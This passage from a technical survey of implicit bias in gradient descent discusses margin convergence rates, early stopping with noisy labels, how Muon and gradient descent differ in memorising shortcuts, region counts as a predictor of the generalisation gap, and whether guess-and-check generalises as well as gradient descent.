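
and two training points, $x=1$ with label $+1$ and $x=-1$ with label $-1$. The best boundary is at 0, a distance of 1 from both. Once the average exponential loss is below 0.5, gradient flow converges in direction to the only KKT point, which has this boundary. Here nothing can go wrong between the KKT point and robustness, so the example isolates the question of whether training gets close to the limit.

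After some time each neuron is active on one training point only. From then on $w_1$ and $b_1$ grow by equal amounts, while $b_2$ grows by as much as $w_2$ falls. The differences $w_1-b_1$ and sums $w_2+b_2$ therefore keep their values. The boundary is at

$$x^*=\frac{b_2-b_1}{w_1-w_2}.$$

The numerator tends to half of $(w_1-b_1)+(w_2+b_2)$, which is almost never zero, and the denominator grows like $\ln t$. Smorodinsky and colleagues prove that for almost all starting weights the distance to the best boundary shrinks like $1/\ln t$, the same rate as in logistic regression.

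Suppose that $w_1=2.8$, $w_2=-0.4$ and both biases are zero at the start. The boundary begins at exactly 0, and training moves it to about 0.19 at time 30. It then moves back slowly, to 0.05 at a loss of $10^{-10}$, and reaches 0.01 only when the loss is about $4\times10^{-52}$.

This rate is prohibitively slow, as Smorodinsky and colleagues say, if one needs the last percent of the largest possible distance, but the network in this example already reaches 95% of that distance at a loss of $10^{-10}$. In their simulations, 2,368 of 10,000 runs with a commonly used random initialisation fit both points. The distribution they derive for the limiting numerator has a median of about 0.38, which puts the boundary of a typical run about 0.016 from the best position at a loss of $10^{-10}$. They expect larger networks to converge at least as slowly, but have no proof. Increasing the step size as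 the loss falls, as Lyu and Li did, is much faster in linear models, though Smorodinsky and colleagues warn that too large a step can permanently switch off a ReLU unit.

### Noisy labels and early stopping

In all of these examples the training labels are correct. The argument from margin to test error relied on this, because the true predictor had to satisfy the constraints of the margin problem. One wrong label breaks the argument. In the earlier example with 10,000 random signs, where the label was the first coordinate, flipping one of the 20 training labels gives the true predictor a score of $-1$ on that training point, and scaling the predictor up makes the score more negative. A predictor that fits all 20 labels must use other coordinates, which carry no information about the labels of new inputs.

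*Benefits of Early Stopping in Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Logistic Regression* studies this situation for linear predictors. The inputs are Gaussian, and the label is $+1$ with probability $1/(1+e^{-\beta^*\cdot x})$ for a true predictor $\beta^*$, so even $\beta^*$ mislabels a fixed share of inputs. But with at least as many dimensions as examples, the training set is still separable, so the limit is the maximum $\ell_2$-margin predictor.

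For every problem of this kind, the classifier is poorly calibrated in this limit. A calibrated classifier predicts the true probabilities, so it outputs 0.7 for an input that has label $+1$ with probability 0.7. As the weights grow without bound, the predicted probability for almost every input tends to 0 or 1, so the calibration error cannot vanish and the expected logistic loss on new data tends to infinity. If gradient descent stops at the right time, its predicted probabilities approach the true ones and its test error approaches the lowest possible value as the number of examples grows.

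The proof uses the norm of the weights instead of the margin. Gradient descent starts from zero with a small step size $\eta$ and stops as soon as its training loss is no higher than that of a comparison predictor $u$, which can be any predictor. One step before stopping, the weights are within a distance $\lVert u\rVert$ of $u$, so their norm is at most $2\lVert u\rVert$, and standard norm-based bounds apply. Early stopping also resembles an explicit penalty. After $t$ steps, the weights point within 45 degrees of the minimiser of the loss plus $\lVert\beta\rVert^2/(2\eta t)$, and their norm is between 0.59 and 3.41 times that of the minimiser.

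Rescaling the weights could correct the predicted probabilities, but not the predicted labels. In a class of problems where only a few directions matter and the dimension is of order $n\ln n$, every predictor that fits all the noisy labels has a test error at least of order $1/\sqrt{\ln n}$ above the minimum. Halving this lower bound requires raising the number of examples to the fourth power, for instance from a thousand to a trillion. Early stopping needs only polynomially many examples to bring the test error close to the minimum. In a simulation with 1,000 examples in 2,000 dimensions, both the logistic loss and the error rate on new data were low at an intermediate stage of training and rose once gradient descent fit all the training labels.

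The stopping time in the theorems depends on $\beta^*$, which is unknown in practice, so the results describe an optimally tuned stopping time. They are consistent with Shamir's theorem that gradient descent never overfits separable data, because that theorem assumes that some predictor separates the whole distribution. They are also consistent with benign overfitting, in which a predictor fits noisy labels and still approaches the lowest possible error, as others have proved for the maximum-margin predictor in certain high-dimensional settings. The paper's point is that stopping early gives calibrated probabilities and can need far fewer examples.

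### When the spectral and Frobenius margins disagree

With wrong labels, some memorisation is unavoidable if the classifier is to fit the training set, and the norm decides how much damage it does. Braun, Hashimoto and Imaizumi (2026), in *Overfitting of Spectral Gradient Descent*, compare gradient descent with idealised Muon. Their classifier is linear, and its inputs are matrices

$$X_i=y_iS+Z_i .$$

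The signal $S$ is common to all examples. The "shortcut" $Z_i$ is a random rank-one matrix of size $\lambda$ that appears in only one example, so it helps only to memorise that example's label. In the collapsed version of the data, all shortcuts share one singular direction, as if each image had one odd pixel, always in the same column. In the dispersed version, the shortcuts spread over many directions.

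Braun and colleagues trained on 100 examples, with $\lambda=125$, a rank-one signal of size 1 and 100,000 dimensions for the shortcuts. They flipped each training label with probability 45% and left the test labels clean. On collapsed data, idealised Muon made almost no test errors, while gradient descent was close to chance. On dispersed data, gradient descent did much better than Muon.

A rough calculation for the limits of training gives the same pattern. On a new input, the output has a part from the signal and a random part from the overlap between the new shortcut and the memorised ones, and only their ratio matters. The table assumes exactly 45 flipped labels.

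| Optimiser and data | Signal part | Typical random part | Estimated test error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent, collapsed | 0.0006 | 0.03 | 49% |
| Gradient descent, dispersed | 0.0006 | 0.0001 | close to 0 |
| Idealised Muon, collapsed | 1 | 0.4 | 0.6% |
| Idealised Muon, dispersed | 0.003 | 0.0125 | 40% |

Muon gives every direction in the gradient the same weight. The collapsed shortcuts add up to a matrix of rank one, so together they get no more weight than the signal. The dispersed shortcuts occupy 100 directions, and each direction gets as much weight as the signal could. Gradient descent doesn't limit the weight of each direction in this way, and it does well when a new shortcut barely overlaps with the old ones, as in the dispersed data.

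The signal fades gradually. At the first step all examples count equally, and since most labels are correct, Muon gives the signal a weight of 1. This step already fits all the training labels, including the flipped ones. For the dispersed data above, the random part is only 0.0125, so the test error is almost zero. But the signal lowers the scores of the flipped examples, so the exponential loss gives them more and more weight until their effect on the signal balances that of the correct examples. Later steps therefore add very little signal. The predictors at the first step and in the limit both have perfect training accuracy, but only the first generalises well.

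Several predictors can share the largest spectral margin here, so the margin alone does not determine which one Muon converges to. Braun and colleagues therefore had to track how each example's weight in the loss changes during training. They found that the small signal left in the limit comes from chance correlations between shortcuts. If the shortcuts are exactly perpendicular, the signal disappears and the error is close to that of random guessing. The theorems concern linear classifiers trained on the full data set, and extending them to practical Muon and to nonlinear models remains open.

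### Counting regions instead of measuring weights

Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Nonlinear Implicit Bias via Region Counts in Input Space*, instead avoid weights altogether, because weight norms depend on how a network's layers are scaled. The distance from the data to the decision boundary does not depend on this scaling, but computing it exactly for a ReLU network is NP-complete, so they count regions. They pick two random training images, label every point on the line between them with the trained network, count the stretches with a constant label, and average the count over many pairs.

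They trained three image classifier architectures on CIFAR-10 with 27 combinations of learning rate, batch size and weight decay. The region count correlated with the generalisation gap (test error minus training error) at 0.98 within each architecture and 0.93 across all three. Across nine architectures, the correlations ranged from 0.84 to 0.98 on CIFAR-100 and from 0.78 to 0.97 on ImageNet. For ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the distance of the weights from their initial values and the average output margin both had a low correlation with the gap.

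This comparison is weaker evidence against margin theory than it looks. Li and colleagues average the margin over the training examples without dividing it by any norm, so doubling the last layer's weights doubles the average. They did not measure the smallest normalised margin, which is the quantity the theorems on gradient descent concern.

The region count also cannot distinguish between linear predictors that fit the same training set, such as $(0.2,0.4)$, $(0,0.5)$ and $(1/3,1/3)$. Any linear predictor splits a line into at most two stretches, so they all have the same count between training points. In the CIFAR-10 runs, the count's correlation with the gap was $-0.53$ at epoch 20 and reached 0.98 only at epoch 100. Randomly cropping and flipping the training images shrank the gap more than the drop in region count would suggest, so the count does not capture everything that affects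 the gap.

Larger learning rates and smaller batches gave fewer regions. Since these settings also affect the gap, the correlation does not prove that fewer regions cause better generalisation. For the learning rate, Li and colleagues offer a partial explanation in a two-layer ReLU network with fixed output weights and squared loss. The number of regions between two inputs is at most the number of neurons active on either, plus 2. Many active neurons make the loss surface sharply curved, and gradient descent with step size $\eta$ tends to settle where the curvature is about $2/\eta$. If it does, the average region count is at most of order $N/(r^2\eta)$, where $N$ is the number of training examples and $r$ the smallest length of an input. With tens of thousands of examples, this bound is far above the roughly three regions they observed.

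### Does generalisation need gradient descent?

The "volume hypothesis" holds that among all the weights that fit the data, those that generalise well fill most of the volume. The architecture would then make most solutions good, and the training algorithm would hardly matter. Guess-and-check tests this directly by drawing random weights until some fit the training data. In the running example, a linear predictor drawn this way from a symmetric Gaussian labels the new input $(1,-0.7)$ positive 45% of the time, whereas the limit of gradient descent always labels it negative.

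Experiments with neural networks have given conflicting results. Chiang and colleagues found that guess-and-check generalised about as well as gradient descent and improved with width. Peleg and Hein identified confounding factors in that experiment. In their own tests, guess-and-check generalised worse than gradient descent, and only gradient descent improved with width.

Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?*, study the question in matrix factorisation, where the task is to recover a low-rank matrix from a few linear measurements. The learned matrix is a product of $L$ weight matrices, sometimes with an activation function in between. If the activation is linear or another odd function, such as tanh, then as the width grows, guess-and-check's chance of a good fit on unmeasured directions approaches that of a single random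 draw that ignores the data. The entries of a very wide random product behave like independent Gaussian numbers, so the measured part carries no information about the rest.

An earlier theorem of Soltanolkotabi and colleagues shows that gradient descent from small random weights recovers the matrix at depth two. The theorem requires the variance of the starting weights to shrink at least as fast as the width to the power $-13.5$. The comparison is therefore between gradient descent from almost zero and guesses with weights of ordinary scale.

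Depth has the opposite effect. A normalised product of many random matrices is close to rank one, regardless of the data. If the true matrix also has rank one and the measurements are suitable, the probability that guess-and-check fits the data but generalises badly is at most of order $1/L$. Guessing works here because a typical deep random network, like the target, is close to rank one.

In experiments with $5\times5$ matrices of rank one and 15 measurements, guess-and-check got worse with width and better with depth. Gradient descent did well throughout with linear and tanh activations, but less well with leaky ReLU units. The theorem on width fixes how closely a guess must fit the data, so it leaves open whether guess-and-check would do well if a closer fit were required at each width. Alexander and colleagues rule this out only under much stronger assumptions. Their loss is squared error,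 so these results do not test whether a large margin is why gradient descent's solutions are good.
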